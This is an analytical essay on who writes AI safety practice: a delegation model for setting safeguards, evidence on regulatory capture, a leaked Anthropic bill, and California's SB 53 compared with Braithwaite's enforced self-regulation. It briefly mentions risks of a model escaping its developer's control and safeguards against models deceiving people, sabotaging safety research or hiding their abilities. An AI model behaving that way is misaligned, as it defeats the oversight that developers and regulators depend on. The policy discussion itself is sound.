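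When b = 0.1, the developer wants safeguards 0.1 below what its model needs, and it can report either "low" (0 to 0.7) or "high" (0.7 to 1). The public sets safeguards at the middle of the reported range, which is 0.35 or 0.85. A developer whose model needs exactly 0.7 wants 0.6, halfway between those two levels, so it has no reason to prefer either report. When b = 0.3, the boundary between the ranges would have to be 1.1, which is off the scale. The developer would always want to report "low", so the public would learn nothing from its report.

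**Delegate fully.** The developer chooses s − b every time, and the public loses b².

**Delegate above a floor.** The developer may choose any level of at least b. If its model needs a level s below 2b, it chooses b, and otherwise it chooses s − b. For b up to 1/2, the first group of models adds 2b³/3 to the average loss and the rest add (1 − 2b)b², for a total of b² − 4b³/3.

| Arrangement | Average loss, b = 0.1 | Average loss, b = 0.3 |
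|---|---|---|
| Ignore the developer | 0.083 | 0.083 |
| Ask for advice | 0.031 | 0.083 |
| Delegate fully | 0.010 | 0.090 |
| Delegate above a floor at b | 0.009 | 0.054 |

When the bias is small, handing the decision to the developer works better than asking for its advice, because advice loses so much detail. A model that needs 0.65 would get 0.55 from the developer, but only 0.35 from a public that had heard "low". In *Authority and Communication in Organizations*, Dessein (2002) concludes more generally that delegation beats communication as long as the conflict of interest is not too large relative to the decision-maker's uncertainty. In this example, once the bias b exceeds about 0.29, the public would do better to choose 0.5 without listening to the developer than to delegate fully.

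The floor helps in both cases. With b = 0.1, it affects only models that need less than 0.2 and reduces the loss from full delegation only a little. With b = 0.3, it affects 60% of models and cuts that loss by 40%. The idea of letting an expert choose only from a permitted set goes back to the economist Bengt Holmström. *Mediation, arbitration and negotiation* (Goltsman, Hörner and colleagues, 2009) proves that a single limit is the best binding arrangement in this setup, even compared with arrangements that decide partly at random. The paper's limit is a cap because its expert wants too much rather than too little.

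To set this floor, the public needs to estimate the developer's bias but doesn't need to know s for any particular model. A regulator that cannot assess the newest model might still be able to judge how much a company gains from weak safeguards.

Binding power matters more here than neutrality. Goltsman and colleagues also consider a neutral mediator who hears from the expert privately and makes a recommendation that the decision-maker can reject. By their formula, the best possible mediator would reduce the loss to 0.030 with b = 0.1 and to 0.070 with b = 0.3. An advisory panel of this kind would be slightly better than direct advice but much worse than an enforceable floor.

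### Where the model fails

Nobody knows the bias b of a real developer, and it probably differs between companies and rises when they are racing to release a product. Some error in setting the floor is tolerable. If the public sets it at 0.1 and the true bias is 0.3, the loss is 0.063 instead of 0.054. If the public sets it at 0.3 and the true bias is 0.1, the loss is 0.015, which is worse than full delegation but half the loss from relying on advice.

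Other models explicitly allow for a hidden bias. Tanner (2018), in *Optimal Delegation Under Unknown Bias*, finds that one limit for every expert is still best if the decision-maker's losses grow steeply enough. Laussel and Long (2019) find that voters should impose both a floor and a cap when they don't know what a politician wants. A cap on safeguards could be useful if a large developer wanted requirements that its smaller rivals could not afford. Laussel and Long also find that the permitted range should be wider when there is more uncertainty about the right policy, which fits the advice to begin with principles and tighten them later.

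Developers are also unsure of s themselves. If their tests remove only half of the uncertainty, measured as variance, the loss from full delegation with b = 0.1 rises from 0.010 to 0.052. This is still better than ignoring the developer, but the bias above which delegation is worse falls from about 0.29 to 0.20. How much developers find out may also depend on who decides. *Leveraging private information when interests diverge* (Dominguez-Martinez and Sloof, 2026) describes earlier work in which workers had to make an effort to become informed and had less incentive to do so when a manager controlled them closely. Similarly, a developer that must follow someone else's rule has less reason to investigate whether it works. But a developer that would have to delay a release after a bad result has a reason not to run the test.

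People are also more honest than the simplest version of the theory predicts. In an experiment by Dominguez-Martinez and Sloof, an informed worker and a manager had the same interests in three situations and opposing interests in a fourth. Workers almost always told the truth when interests agreed and distorted it when they conflicted. Laboratory subjects are a weak guide to companies with billions of dollars at stake, but a developer might plausibly give reliable advice on most safeguards and poor advice on the one that would delay its next release.

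In theory, the manager in that experiment should give the worker complete freedom if their interests agree more than 70% of the time. If they agree between about 52% and 70% of the time, the manager should rule out the project the worker might abuse. Below that, the manager should leave the worker no choice. The managers did impose tighter limits as conflict became more likely, but they often preferred to keep the decision and ask for advice.

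Another assumption of the model is that nobody can check what the expert says. A safety case could be far more informative than the advice in the table because it contains test results that a reviewer may be able to repeat. Dessein finds that keeping a veto over the expert's choice usually makes the decision-maker worse off, unless the conflict of interest is extreme. An expert who fears refusal may propose whatever will pass, so the decision-maker learns less from the proposal. A regulator that can reject a safety case could face the same problem, though less severely if it can check the evidence.

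The standard formula makes full delegation look worse than it should because it lets the developer choose a level below zero when s is smaller than b, which makes little sense for safeguards. If zero is the minimum, the loss from full delegation at b = 0.3 is 0.072 instead of 0.090, and delegation stops being worthwhile at a bias of about 0.33. The conclusion against full delegation at b = 0.3 is therefore quite sensitive to whether negative levels are allowed, although the floor still does better.

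A more serious problem for the developers is that the squared loss treats safeguards that are too strict and safeguards that are too weak by the same amount as equally bad. For a frontier model, excessive safeguards might annoy customers and slow useful research, while inadequate ones could contribute to mass deaths. If a shortfall harms the public four times as much as an equal excess, the best floor in the model doubles, from b to 2b.

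## The case that industry authorship leads to regulatory capture

The floor in the biased-expert model protects the public only if the public sets it. If developers can influence whoever sets the floor, they may get a low one, which puts the public back close to full delegation. This is the worry behind regulatory capture, the steering of rules or regulators towards an industry's interest and away from the public's. Four ordinary processes can produce capture without bribery or even bad faith, and an industry that has already written the field's good practice has an advantage in most of them.

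### How an industry gains influence

The economist George Stigler concluded in *The Theory of Economic Regulation* (1971) that an industry generally acquires its own regulation, which is "designed and operated primarily for its benefit". Dickinson (2026), in *Law Proofing the Future*, applies the idea to large technology companies. A badly designed rule can bring big benefits to a few of them while everyone else shares the cost, and those people rarely organise because each has little at stake.

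In the earlier example, each of three developers saves £2 million a year by not buying the better filter, which exposes the public to £30 million a year in expected harm, or 50p for each of 60 million people. A developer could sensibly spend hundreds of thousands of pounds arguing against the filter, but hardly anyone would write a letter to save 50p. Industry hired 85% of the lobbyists who worked on AI issues in Washington in 2023, according to figures cited in *How Do AI Companies “Fine-Tune” Policy?*, by Wei, Ezell and colleagues. The imbalance isn't inevitable, because a frightening danger can bring voters and donors to the other side. The R Street Institute, a free-market think tank, points to a Pew poll in which 57% of Americans rated AI's risks to society as high.

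Wendy Wagner, a law professor, described a different advantage in *Administrative Law, Filter Failure, and Information Capture* (2010). American agencies must consider the comments they receive on a proposed rule, so a company can submit more technical material than officials or public-interest groups have time to read. With frontier AI, officials have more often had too little information than too much. Wei and colleagues heard about companies withholding or selecting information in nine of their 17 interviews with policy experts, and about overload in only one. One interviewee cited GPT-4, about which OpenAI published less than it had about earlier models. In both cases, officials rely on the company to tell them which facts matter.

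In his 2013 work on financial regulation, James Kwak argued that officials may come to see a problem as the industry sees it because they identify with its people, admire them or move in the same circles. An interviewee told Wei and colleagues that elected officials like to be close to "the cool tech CEO". Another described executives who argue that the people who build AI understand it too well to be afraid of it. But none of the interviewees thought that regulators identified with AI companies the way Kwak believed financial regulators had identified with banks.

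People also move between government and industry, which economists call the revolving door. An official who hopes for a job may go easy on a future employer, and a former official can sell contacts. Haris Tabakovic and Thomas Wollmann found in 2018 that US patent examiners granted more patents to the firms that later hired them.

The AI examples are more anecdotal. Cédric O, a former senior French official, co-founded the AI company Mistral and then lobbied for an exemption from the EU AI Act that would have helped the company. The top aide to Chuck Schumer, then the US Senate majority leader, became a policy executive at Microsoft. Microsoft was later the only company with two representatives at Schumer's first forum on AI. An extra seat at a meeting is weak evidence, and the interviewees disagreed about whether the revolving door was a serious problem yet. Governments also need people who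 have trained frontier models, so a strict ban on moving between government and industry would make governments more dependent on the companies for information.

### Too weak or too strict

Critics use "capture" for two opposite fears. One is that developers will get rules too weak to protect the public, which the political scientist Daniel Carpenter calls "corrosive capture". Most of Wei and colleagues' interviewees worried about this. Their examples included exemptions for particular companies, requirements that fall on the businesses that use a model rather than on its developer, and industry self-regulation.

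The other fear is that large developers will get rules so strict that smaller rivals cannot afford to comply. The R Street Institute explains this with Bruce Yandle's theory of "Bootleggers and Baptists". Baptists supported bans on Sunday alcohol sales for moral reasons, and bootleggers profited because legal sellers had to close. In AI, R Street casts safety advocates as the Baptists, most of them sincere, and the leading developers as the bootleggers. It says these developers have a motive to limit competition, which has cut the price of generative AI of a given quality by about 80% since 2023.

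Only three of the 17 interviews touched on the use of AI policy to affect competition, and two of the three interviewees were doubtful. One said that regulatory barriers to entry don't matter when a training run costs billions of dollars. That may be true of companies trying to reach the frontier, but it is less convincing for smaller developers that a broadly drafted law might also cover.

A single rule could justify both fears. A former congressional staffer told Wei and colleagues that large companies may want to write their existing practices into law, so that they avoid new spending while competitors have to catch up. Suppose a regulator required the 90% filter plus an annual audit costing £5 million. The three leading developers could keep their existing filters. The audit would cost 0.05% of revenue for a developer earning £10 billion a year, and 25% for a start-up earning £20 million.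 The public would get the weaker filter and probably fewer companies to choose from.

Critics also disagree about the role of safety arguments. R Street fears that they provide moral cover for excessive rules. *Anti-Regulatory AI* (Rui-Jie Yew and Brian Judge, 2025) argues almost the reverse. According to the summary in *Honest Brokers in AI Regulation* (Tran, Gueorguieva and colleagues, 2026), it holds that technical claims about safety can divert oversight into voluntary standards that favor AI companies. The White House Accord fits that account better so far, since it is voluntary and imposes nothing on smaller labs.

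The two fears lead to different remedies. R Street recommends private governance, including voluntary standards bodies and insurers, partly because it expects competing private arrangements to be harder to capture than a single regulator. Someone who fears weak rules would object that this leaves the leading developers' practice as the standard, with even fewer checks on it.

### What AI policy experts reported

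Wei and colleagues conducted their interviews, including one group interview, in January and February 2024. They spoke to current and former congressional staff, academics, and people at think tanks, advocacy groups and a foundation, mostly in the United States. They did not approach anyone who then worked for a company developing general-purpose models. The interviewer showed each expert a list of possible channels of influence and asked which ones mattered most in AI policy at the time.

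| Channel | Interviews that named it | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Agenda-setting | 15 | Promoting a company's own practices as the default standard |
| Advocacy | 13 | Private meetings and dinners with officials |
| Academic capture | 10 | Funding university labs that need computing power |
| Information management | 9 | Withholding details of training data |
| Status | 7 | Officials' deference to famous executives |
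| Media capture | 7 | Sponsoring articles and media events |
| Donations and gifts | 4 | Supporting candidates who oppose regulation |
| Information overload | 1 | Flooding a consultation with comments |
| Procedural obstruction | 1 | Delaying the work of a standards body |

Agenda-setting is the category closest to the question of who writes good practice. Examples included Anthropic's responsible scaling policy and the 2023 White House commitments, and one interviewee thought that such announcements in effect set the agenda for regulation. The category also covered warnings that regulation would lose the United States a race with China, so the 15 interviews can't be counted as 15 complaints about company-written standards. Wei and colleagues say that agenda-setting is not always harmful and that self-regulation can often be beneficial.

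The counts show which channels these experts considered important after seeing a list, but they don't measure how much any channel changed policy. The researchers found interviewees partly through referrals and looked only for harmful influence. A developer's employee might have described some of the same dinners as ordinary consultation. The interviews took place before the Seoul commitments, California's law and the White House Accord, all of which gave company-written frameworks a larger role. Most of the experts did not think industry had already captured US policy on general-purpose AI, though many were uneasy about how much influence it had.

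### Who brings evidence to regulators

Wagner's theory suggests that companies could overwhelm public consultations with technical material. If they were doing so, their comments should contain more evidence than anyone else's. Tran and colleagues tested this in November 2026 on 2,664 comments about AI that organisations and individuals had sent to ten US federal agencies. They used language models to extract the sources each comment cited, then compared comments of equal length.

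Businesses cited less than every other kind of organisation. Universities, government bodies, civil society groups and trade associations made 1.7 to 2.4 times as many citations, and universities cited research articles at about eight times the rate of businesses. Trade associations, which often represent the same businesses, cited legal sources at more than three times the rate businesses did. Companies may leave formal legal argument to their associations.

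Tran and colleagues expected businesses to cite their own work more than other commenters did, but found no reliable difference. Thirty-eight commenters, including 13 civil society groups and 10 businesses, made 55% of all self-citations. Of the businesses' self-citations, 64% were to papers that had not yet passed peer review, compared with 38% for universities. The business figure is based on only 117 citations.

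This is good evidence against one version of information capture, in which companies win by overwhelming an agency with references. It is much weaker evidence against the version that matters most for frontier AI, because a developer can influence an agency with unpublished test results or a private briefing, which a count of citations would miss. The researchers also did not measure whether any comment changed a rule. They cite Alexander Love's study of 854 federal rules, which found that about two-thirds of agencies' references to public comments came with no change to the binding text. One of Wei and colleagues' interviewees thought the most important stage might come before anyone drafts a proposal, when the public has nothing to comment on.

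### What would count as proof

An accusation of capture is easy to make, because almost any rule suits some company. Daniel Carpenter and David Moss set a demanding standard of proof in *Preventing Regulatory Capture* (2013), a book they edited. Someone alleging capture needs to show three things:

1. A defensible account of what the public interest requires.
2. A shift of policy away from it and towards the industry's interest.
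3. Action by the industry that caused the shift, and an intention to cause it.

Suppose a regulator proposes to require the 99% filter and then settles for 90% after meeting the three developers. The first part is fairly easy to show, because the better filter averts far more harm than it costs. The change from 99% to 90% satisfies the second. The third would need evidence about the meetings, because the developers might have given the regulator a good reason to change its mind, such as evidence that the better filter blocked thousands of medical researchers.

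For real AI policy, even the first part is difficult. Wei and colleagues' interviewees suggested 14 goals for regulation. Preventing harm came up in 15 interviews, but no other goal came up in more than seven.

The second part of the test creates a problem for the case against developers. Showing a shift requires an earlier public policy for comparison, and there may be none where the companies wrote the first version of a practice. The test will therefore tend to miss successful agenda-setting, the channel that the experts named most often. An investigator could instead ask what an independent body with the same information would have written, but the answer would be much more speculative than a comparison of two drafts.

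### The bill that Anthropic circulated

On 16 October 2026 Politico published a confidential draft of a federal AI safety bill that Anthropic had been circulating in Congress. Stanciuc (2026), in *Anthropic to revise its leaked AI safety bill after a safety backlash*, and Hashim (2026), in *Anthropic’s weak AI bill undermines its ‘safety first’ approach*, set out its main provisions:

- **Evaluators:** Independent evaluators would assess developers and register with the Commerce Department. They could certify themselves, and a developer could pay them as long as the payment did not depend on the result.
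- **Blocking a model:** The department would have to persuade a federal court that a model posed a foreseeable and imminent risk of more than $1 billion in damage, or of death or serious injury to more than 50 people. The risk would have to come from a biological weapon, a cyberattack or a model escaping its developer's control.
- **Standards:** The department could not set standards for evaluators or for what counts as a safe model.
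- **State laws:** The bill would override some state laws on disclosure, outside evaluation and incident reporting.

The provision on standards matters most for who writes good practice, because it would leave no federal body able to recognise a practice as the standard for judging developers. The power to block a model would not make up for this, since it is meant for emergencies and an ordinary weak filter would be far too minor to trigger it.

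Charlie Bullock of LawAI, a legal research group, predicted that evaluators would compete to offer the least bothersome audit at the lowest price. Nathan Calvin of Encode, an advocacy group, pointed out that the court would have to consider the harm of blocking a model but not the harm of leaving it available. Hashim judged the draft much weaker than the FRONTIER Act, a bipartisan bill from July that does set requirements for evaluators. He also credited it with better provisions on company security, containment failures and the automation of AI research.

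*Anthropic Does Not Understand Why Its Draft Bill Was Unacceptable and Troubling* (Mowshowitz, 2026) quotes and disputes a reply from Anthony Cimino, who leads Anthropic's federal affairs team. Cimino said that the draft translated Anthropic's published policy framework into legislative language and did not include everything the company wanted. The thresholds came from California law. He defended a meaningful role for the courts because a government could abuse the power to halt a model, but agreed that the bar for using that power must not be so high that nobody ever uses it. He promised to revise the wording on state laws, in particular to make clear that states could set standards for evaluators. Mowshowitz answered that a dangerous model must be taken down before the case is argued, since some mistakes cannot be undone.

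Dario Amodei went further in a long post in December, which *一边训练Claude，一边给AI“踩刹车”？* (2026), from the Chinese news site 凤凰网科技, reproduces in translation. He accepted responsibility for two mistakes: Anthropic had packaged the text so that it looked like a complete bill, and the override of state laws was too broad. He wrote that he had not read the draft because it was never a serious attempt to pass a law. He also argued that an agency with unlimited power to block models may become lax, whereas one that must justify itself in court has to be rigorous. This is plausible, but he named no agency as an example, and the argument doesn't explain why the court should hear about only one side's harms.

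The industry's action is clear by Carpenter and Moss's standard. According to Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Quietly Pitches Congress a Draft AI Safety Bill, Politico Reports* (2026), a spokesperson confirmed the draft in October and called its contents "sensible policies", so it is harder to dismiss the text as a rough exercise. The intent is less clear. Hashim saw business interests winning out over safety, but also a company protecting itself from an executive branch that had targeted it. Someone at Anthropic could sincerely have believed in court review as protection from the executive branch, even if it also served the company's business interests.

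People also disagree about what the public interest requires, at least on blocking, where speed has to be balanced against the abuse of power. A clear view is easier to defend on standards. Even Schuett and colleagues, who would begin with broad principles, want regulators to turn them into specific rules as practices settle. The draft would have prevented the department from doing so.

The allegation fails on the remaining part, the shift in policy, because Congress had not adopted the draft and criticism had pushed Anthropic towards a stronger version within days. Anthropic did try to shape the rules that would bind it, in a way that would have kept the standard for judging it out of public control. This would become evidence of capture only if similar provisions became law through the company's efforts.

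### When developers disagree or ask for more

Amodei rejects the broader theory as well. While working on SB 1047, a California AI safety bill that the governor vetoed in 2024, he read the economics of regulatory capture. He concluded that capture does happen in some industries, but that critics' use of the idea against AI regulation makes almost no sense. One of his arguments is that AI developers don't act as a bloc. By his account, Anthropic proposed amendments to SB 1047 and cautiously supported the amended bill, while the other large companies remained strongly opposed.

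Disagreement of this kind weakens Stigler's theory, which works best when the companies in an industry want the same thing. It also gives officials a way to check what each company tells them. But Amodei's own account contains some of the best evidence for regulatory capture. He judged that SB 1047 would almost certainly fail unless at least one large AI company was neutral towards it. He says the legislator who wrote California's later law, SB 53, had to make compromises to win neutrality from a large developer other than Anthropic. If this is right, developers who disagreed about nearly everything else still had close to a veto over how strict the law could be.

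Some developers have also asked for stricter rules. 凤凰网科技 quotes Anthropic's Dario Amodei promising to support mandatory testing and audits, employee-level access for evaluators, and waiting periods to slow the use of AI to build better AI. He wants federal law to be mainly a minimum that states can exceed. *Dario Amodei Again Urges Congress to Regulate AI* (Terry, 2026) reports that his proposals were not warmly received outside Anthropic. Public support does not prove that a company wants regulation, since Wei and colleagues note that many companies that favor it in public are much less supportive in private.

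The theory becomes impossible to refute if it treats a developer that asks for weak rules as capturing the regulator and one that asks for strict rules as shutting out its rivals. It is more useful to ask which companies a particular rule would burden most. Mandatory audits have fixed costs that weigh most heavily on small companies, so R Street's suspicion is reasonable in that case. A waiting period before a company may use its newest model for AI research would burden the leaders most, because they have the most advanced models. It is hard to describe a leading developer as a bootlegger if it supports such a rule and still supports it when the bill comes to a vote.

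## The case for company-written rules that the law enforces

In *Enforced Self-Regulation* (1982), the criminologist John Braithwaite argued that detailed government rules caused delay and discouraged innovation, but that it was naive to trust companies to regulate themselves. He proposed that each company write its own rules, which an agency would check and the law would enforce. California now applies part of this model to frontier developers, but without the agency check.

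### The original design

Braithwaite's system would work like this:

1. The government compels each company to write rules that fit its own circumstances.
2. An agency approves the rules or sends them back for being too weak. Citizens' groups can comment, and the agency may not approve anything below minimum standards set by the legislature.
3. The company sets up an independent compliance group to monitor whether its staff follow the rules. Government inspectors mainly audit this group, with occasional spot checks of their own.
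4. If managers overrule the group, its director must tell the agency. A director who keeps quiet commits a crime.
5. Breaking the approved rules is an offence.

Braithwaite relied on insiders because he had seen how much more they could find. At one drug company's Australian plant, three inspectors from headquarters arrived unannounced twice a year and stayed for over a week. The government sent one inspector for one day a year, and the staff knew when to expect the visit. But a company may not want to correct the violations it finds, so the director has to report being overruled. If a frontier developer's compliance group advised against releasing a model with a weak filter, the chief executive could still release it, but the director would have to tell the agency.

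The minimum standards could also come from outside the industry. Braithwaite suggested that Congress could tell the mine safety agency not to accept the existing "state of the art" when it approved a company's rules. In 1974, American underground miners died at work at a rate of 0.75 per thousand, compared with 0.19 in Britain. If an AI regulator had a similar instruction, a developer could not defend a 90% filter by pointing out that its rivals used the same one.

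The law already enforced some company-written rules in 1982. American coal companies wrote their own plans for supporting mine roofs, and the mine safety agency approved them. After a roof fall killed a miner, a court sentenced an official of the Vanhoose Coal Company to 60 days in prison for failing to follow an approved plan. Chrysler had to pay penalties for departing from the specifications it had submitted for its cars, even though it argued that their emissions were within federal limits. Penalizing AI developers for breaking their own rules would be useful because a regulator could act on a broken safeguard before anyone was hurt.

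Government approval of company-written rules can also fail. Airlines draft the procedures for new routes and aviation authorities approve them, but Braithwaite partly blamed poor official scrutiny for the Antarctic crash of an Air New Zealand sightseeing flight carrying 257 people.

Ayres and Braithwaite included a revised version of the proposal in their 1992 book, *Responsive Regulation*, as one level of a pyramid of strategies. A government would try ordinary self-regulation first, then enforced self-regulation, and finally its own rules if companies abused the freedom.

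### What California and New York adopted

SB 53, California's transparency law for frontier AI, has applied since January 2026. New York's Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act is not yet in force, and Public.Law's *N.Y. General Business Law Section 1424*, checked in November, still lists 1 January 2027 as its effective date. Governor Kathy Hochul signed the act in December 2025 but objected that the original bill imposed broad duties "without adequate specificity", according to Davis Wright Tremaine's *NY Overhauls Transparency and Governance Requirements for Frontier AI Developers* (2026). In March 2026 she signed amendments that brought the act close to California's law.

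The table compares Braithwaite's design with the California statute in AGORA's *California SB 53 September 2025* (2025) and the amended New York text in the New York State Senate's *S. 8828*. In both states, the framework duties apply to developers that have annual revenue above $500 million and train models with more than 10²⁶ computing operations.

| | Original design | California SB 53 | New York RAISE Act (from January 2027) |
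|---|---|---|---|
| Who writes the rules | The company | The company | The company |
| Who approves them | An agency, after public comment | Nobody | Nobody |
| Required contents | Rules that meet legislated minimum standards | How the company "approaches" ten topics, including risk thresholds, safeguards, outside assessment and security | How it "handles" the same ten topics, described "in detail" |
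| What the company publishes | Its rules, on a public register | Its framework, and a report with each new model that summarises its risk assessments | The same |
| What it reports to the state | Any case in which managers overrule the compliance group | Serious incidents within 15 days; regular summaries of risks from internal use | Serious incidents within 72 hours; regular summaries of risks from internal use; details of its ownership |
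| Penalty for breaking its own rules | Prosecution, with penalties left to the legislature | Up to $1 million per violation | Up to $1 million at first, then up to $3 million per violation |
| How it can change them | With the agency's approval | Freely, if it publishes the new text and its reasons within 30 days of a material change | The same |

Both states kept company-written rules and the penalty for breaking them, but left out the agency's power to reject the rules. The ten topics are the minimum that the rules must cover, which is much weaker than a minimum standard of safety. Neither law, for example, limits how high a developer can set its thresholds for dangerous capabilities.

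The compliance group is mostly missing as well. A developer has to describe the internal governance that ensures it follows its framework, but SB 53 does not require an independent unit. It does protect employees who work on serious risks if they report a substantial danger or a violation to the Attorney General. These employees may speak up, whereas Braithwaite's compliance director would have to. (The internal checking teams in the White House Accord are closer to his idea, but they are voluntary.)

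An earlier version of SB 53 would have required independent audits starting in 2030. According to a California Assembly committee analysis, legislators dropped that requirement, along with other provisions, to address opponents' concerns.

The closest of Braithwaite's precedents is the American system for oil spills in the early 1980s. Companies wrote their own prevention plans, faced penalties of up to $5,000 a day for departing from them, and showed them to the environmental agency only if a spill occurred. Even there, a professional engineer had to certify that the plan followed good engineering practice, and SB 53 has no equivalent requirement.

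California requires a developer's framework to cover ten topics, the first of which is how the developer incorporates national standards, international standards and "industry-consensus best practices". The legislature also found that the major developers had already made publishing a framework an industry best practice. The law therefore gave legal force to a practice that companies had developed, and it refers them to industry practice for some of the framework's contents.

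Federal law could still displace all this, since SB 53 does not apply where federal law preempts it. In December 2025 President Trump ordered federal agencies to challenge state AI laws that obstructed a "minimally burdensome national standard", according to Davis Wright Tremaine's *New York Enacts RAISE Act for AI Transparency Amid Federal Preemption Debate* (2025). An executive order cannot repeal a state law by itself. That would take a successful court challenge or an act of Congress, such as the one proposed in the draft bill that Anthropic circulated in October 2026.

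### What supporters see in it

Company-written rules can be tailored to each company. A developer that lets anyone download its model weights needs different safeguards from one that keeps them on its own servers, and a single detailed rule might be useless for one of them. Executives at leading drug companies also told Braithwaite that uniform government rules had sometimes forced them to use second-best methods, which is a self-interested but believable complaint.

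A company can also change its own rules faster than a legislature can change a law. If researchers discovered a new way to bypass filters, an agency could tell every developer to respond at once, and the willing ones would improve while the agency argued with the rest. Under SB 53 nobody can give that instruction, so how fast each developer responds depends on its willingness.

Braithwaite expected companies to be more committed to rules they had written themselves. American mining companies had obtained about 600 exemptions from standard safety rules since 1977 by proposing alternatives that were at least as safe. Regulators rarely had to cite them for breaking the alternatives, which officials attributed to the companies' commitment. But citations could also have been rare because inspectors seldom looked or because the alternatives were easy to follow.

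Publication also has a benefit that doesn't depend on commitment. Researchers, journalists and customers can compare frameworks, ask why one company's threshold is the weakest, and check whether each company does what its framework says. Breaking a promise was once only embarrassing, but it can now lead to a lawsuit from the Attorney General. Future of Privacy Forum's *California's SB 53* reports that supporters saw the law as a critical first step, and that Governor Gavin Newsom called it a blueprint for other states.

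### Why a vague promise is safer

However, a company can avoid breaking its rules by writing ones that are hard to break. Suppose two developers, A and B, each receive 100,000 dangerous requests a year.

Developer A's framework bars it from releasing a model unless the model's filter stops at least 99% of dangerous requests in a fixed test. The filter on its newest model stops 98%, but A releases the model anyway because a rival is about to launch. If the test reflects real use, 2,000 of every 100,000 dangerous requests will get through. A has clearly broken its own framework and could owe up to $1 million.

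Developer B has promised to "apply safeguards appropriate to the level of risk". Its filter stops 90% of 100,000 dangerous requests, so 10,000 get through, five times as many as Developer A lets through. B has assessed the risk, recorded that the filter seemed appropriate and published a summary, so a prosecutor would struggle to show that it broke any rule.

Suppose A plans four releases next year and expects its filter to miss the 99% mark on two of them. If each miss counts as one violation and brings the maximum penalty, A would owe $2 million if the state caught both, or $500,000 on average if the state caught one in four. Improving the filter enough to keep the promise would cost $2 million, while a lawyer could replace "99%" with "appropriate" in a few hours.

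SB 53 would let A make that change if it published the new wording and a justification. A could make the change just before a release and explain it up to 30 days later, although leaving the old promise on its website in the meantime might count as a misleading statement. The penalty therefore gives A a reason to improve its filter only if weakening the promise would hurt A in some other way, such as by driving away customers or staff or damaging its reputation.

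B could still violate SB 53, which also bans materially false or misleading statements about serious risks and how a developer manages them. If B's own scientists had concluded that the 90% filter was inadequate, calling it appropriate could be illegal. But the ban exempts good-faith statements that were reasonable in the circumstances, and B could point out that other developers used the same filter. Common practice would then protect B even though B's framework never mentioned it.

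Braithwaite had seen this problem in accounting, where laws that required "true and fair" accounts were nearly useless to prosecutors because a company could always find an eminent accountant to defend what it had done. He wanted company-written rules partly because they would be precise enough to enforce. But a company has little reason to write a precise rule unless an agency can reject a vague one. SB 53 doesn't require an agency to approve companies' rules, so those rules can also be too vague to enforce.

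Even if the agency had to approve the rules, he expected many companies to slip in provisions whose implications it missed, since their lawyers would study the rules more closely than any official. He admitted there was "no satisfactory answer" to this, except that companies find loopholes in government rules too. He suspected that short rules for one company would be no easier to evade than complicated rules for everyone, but left that for researchers to test.

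### Making vague promises harder to write

Legislators could require more specific contents. New York's requirement of detail is a small step, since a court might find that B's one-line promise describes nothing "in detail". A bill from May 2026, New York State Senate's *S. 10456* (2026), would go much further. According to LegiList's *S 10456* (2026), a state office would set minimum standards for frameworks to prevent unreasonable levels of catastrophic risk. If the office set a 99% minimum for filters, B would have to improve and A could no longer rewrite its promise. The bill went to a committee on the day it was introduced, and LegiList lists no later action.

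A minimum standard would also need a larger penalty. Even if A could not weaken its rule, paying $500,000 in fines would be cheaper than spending $2 million on the filter if the state caught only one breach in four. The maximum penalty for one violation is 0.2% of annual revenue for a company that just meets the $500 million revenue threshold, and a smaller share for the leading developers, which earn far more.

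In August 2026, after the Hugging Face breach, OpenAI also called for SB 53 to go further, though it had lobbied against the bill the year before. An expert told Fortune (2026) that a stricter law might also hold back OpenAI's competitors.

Approval would deal with vagueness more directly, because an official could refuse B's framework until B explained what "appropriate" means. Cost, the usual objection, is less persuasive for AI than for most industries. American mine officials told Braithwaite that most plans took them a couple of person-days to approve, and that unusual ones took up to 30. At 30 days each, a dozen AI frameworks would take 360 person-days a year, less than the working time of two full-time staff. If each framework took ten times as long, the agency would need about 16 people. Paying them would be easier than finding 16 people who can tell whether a developer's test is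 any good and who won't leave to work for the developer.

New York will have part of what this approach needs. The RAISE Act creates an office in the Department of Financial Services that can make rules to implement the Act and consider requiring developers to submit their frameworks, but the Act doesn't expressly give it the power to reject one. Another New York bill, the State Senate's *An Act to amend the general business law*, concerns outside verifiers whom a developer would hire to check that it follows its own framework. Such a verifier could catch A's breach, but would probably pass B if that check were its only task.

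Public comparison needs no new agency. A journalist could compare the two frameworks and ask B why it has no number. This works best when customers or investors care about the answer, and companies may be justified in redacting some details to protect trade secrets or security. Every company's lawyers can also see from the published frameworks which vague wording has gone unchallenged. Braithwaite expected companies to copy large blocks of rules from one another. This would save work, but without review it would also spread the weakest acceptable text.

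### The allegations against OpenAI

The first public dispute over SB 53 was about wording, and it arose within about five weeks of the law taking effect. In February 2026 OpenAI released GPT-5.3-Codex, a coding model that it rated "high" for cybersecurity risk under its own Preparedness Framework. The Midas Project, a nonprofit watchdog, alleged that at that rating the framework required extra safeguards against the model deceiving people, sabotaging safety research or hiding its abilities, and that OpenAI had not put them in place. *OpenAI disputes watchdog’s claim it violated California’s new AI safety law* (Nolan, 2026) describes both sides.

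OpenAI said it was confident that it had complied. It argued that the extra safeguards were necessary only if high cyber risk came "in conjunction with" long-range autonomy, the ability to work independently for long periods. It conceded that the framework was "ambiguous" and had explained its intended meaning in the safety report released with the model. Its tests and internal experts had found no such autonomy, though OpenAI acknowledged that it had no definitive way to measure this and relied on substitute tests. Nathan Calvin of Encode replied that the wording did not look ambiguous to him. The Midas Project pointed out that a less advanced OpenAI model had already topped benchmarks for autonomous work.

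OpenAI may well be right about what it meant, but it wrote the rule, explained it when releasing the model, and chose the tests that showed the rule did not apply. If a court accepted a developer's reading whenever its text was unclear, developers would have a good reason to leave it unclear. An agency that had approved the framework could have settled the rule's meaning beforehand.

The Midas Project made a simpler accusation in September. Forlini (2026) reports in *OpenAI may have violated California’s AI safety law with latest model releases* that OpenAI had published a second document, its Frontier Governance Framework, in May to comply with the law. The framework committed OpenAI to placing each new model in one of three risk tiers for cyber offense, weapons of mass destruction, harmful manipulation and loss of control. OpenAI then released GPT-5.6 and GPT-6 Astra without publishing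 any tiers. It did publish assessments under the older Preparedness Framework, but the Midas Project says that framework does not assess loss of control.

OpenAI again said it was confident in its compliance. It described the older framework as the foundation of its approach and the newer one as an explanation of how its practices fit particular regulations. This leaves it unclear which document a court should hold OpenAI to. The missing tiers are still much easier to check than a coding model's autonomy. The May framework therefore shows that a developer may make a precise promise under SB 53, and why its lawyers might advise against making another precise promise.

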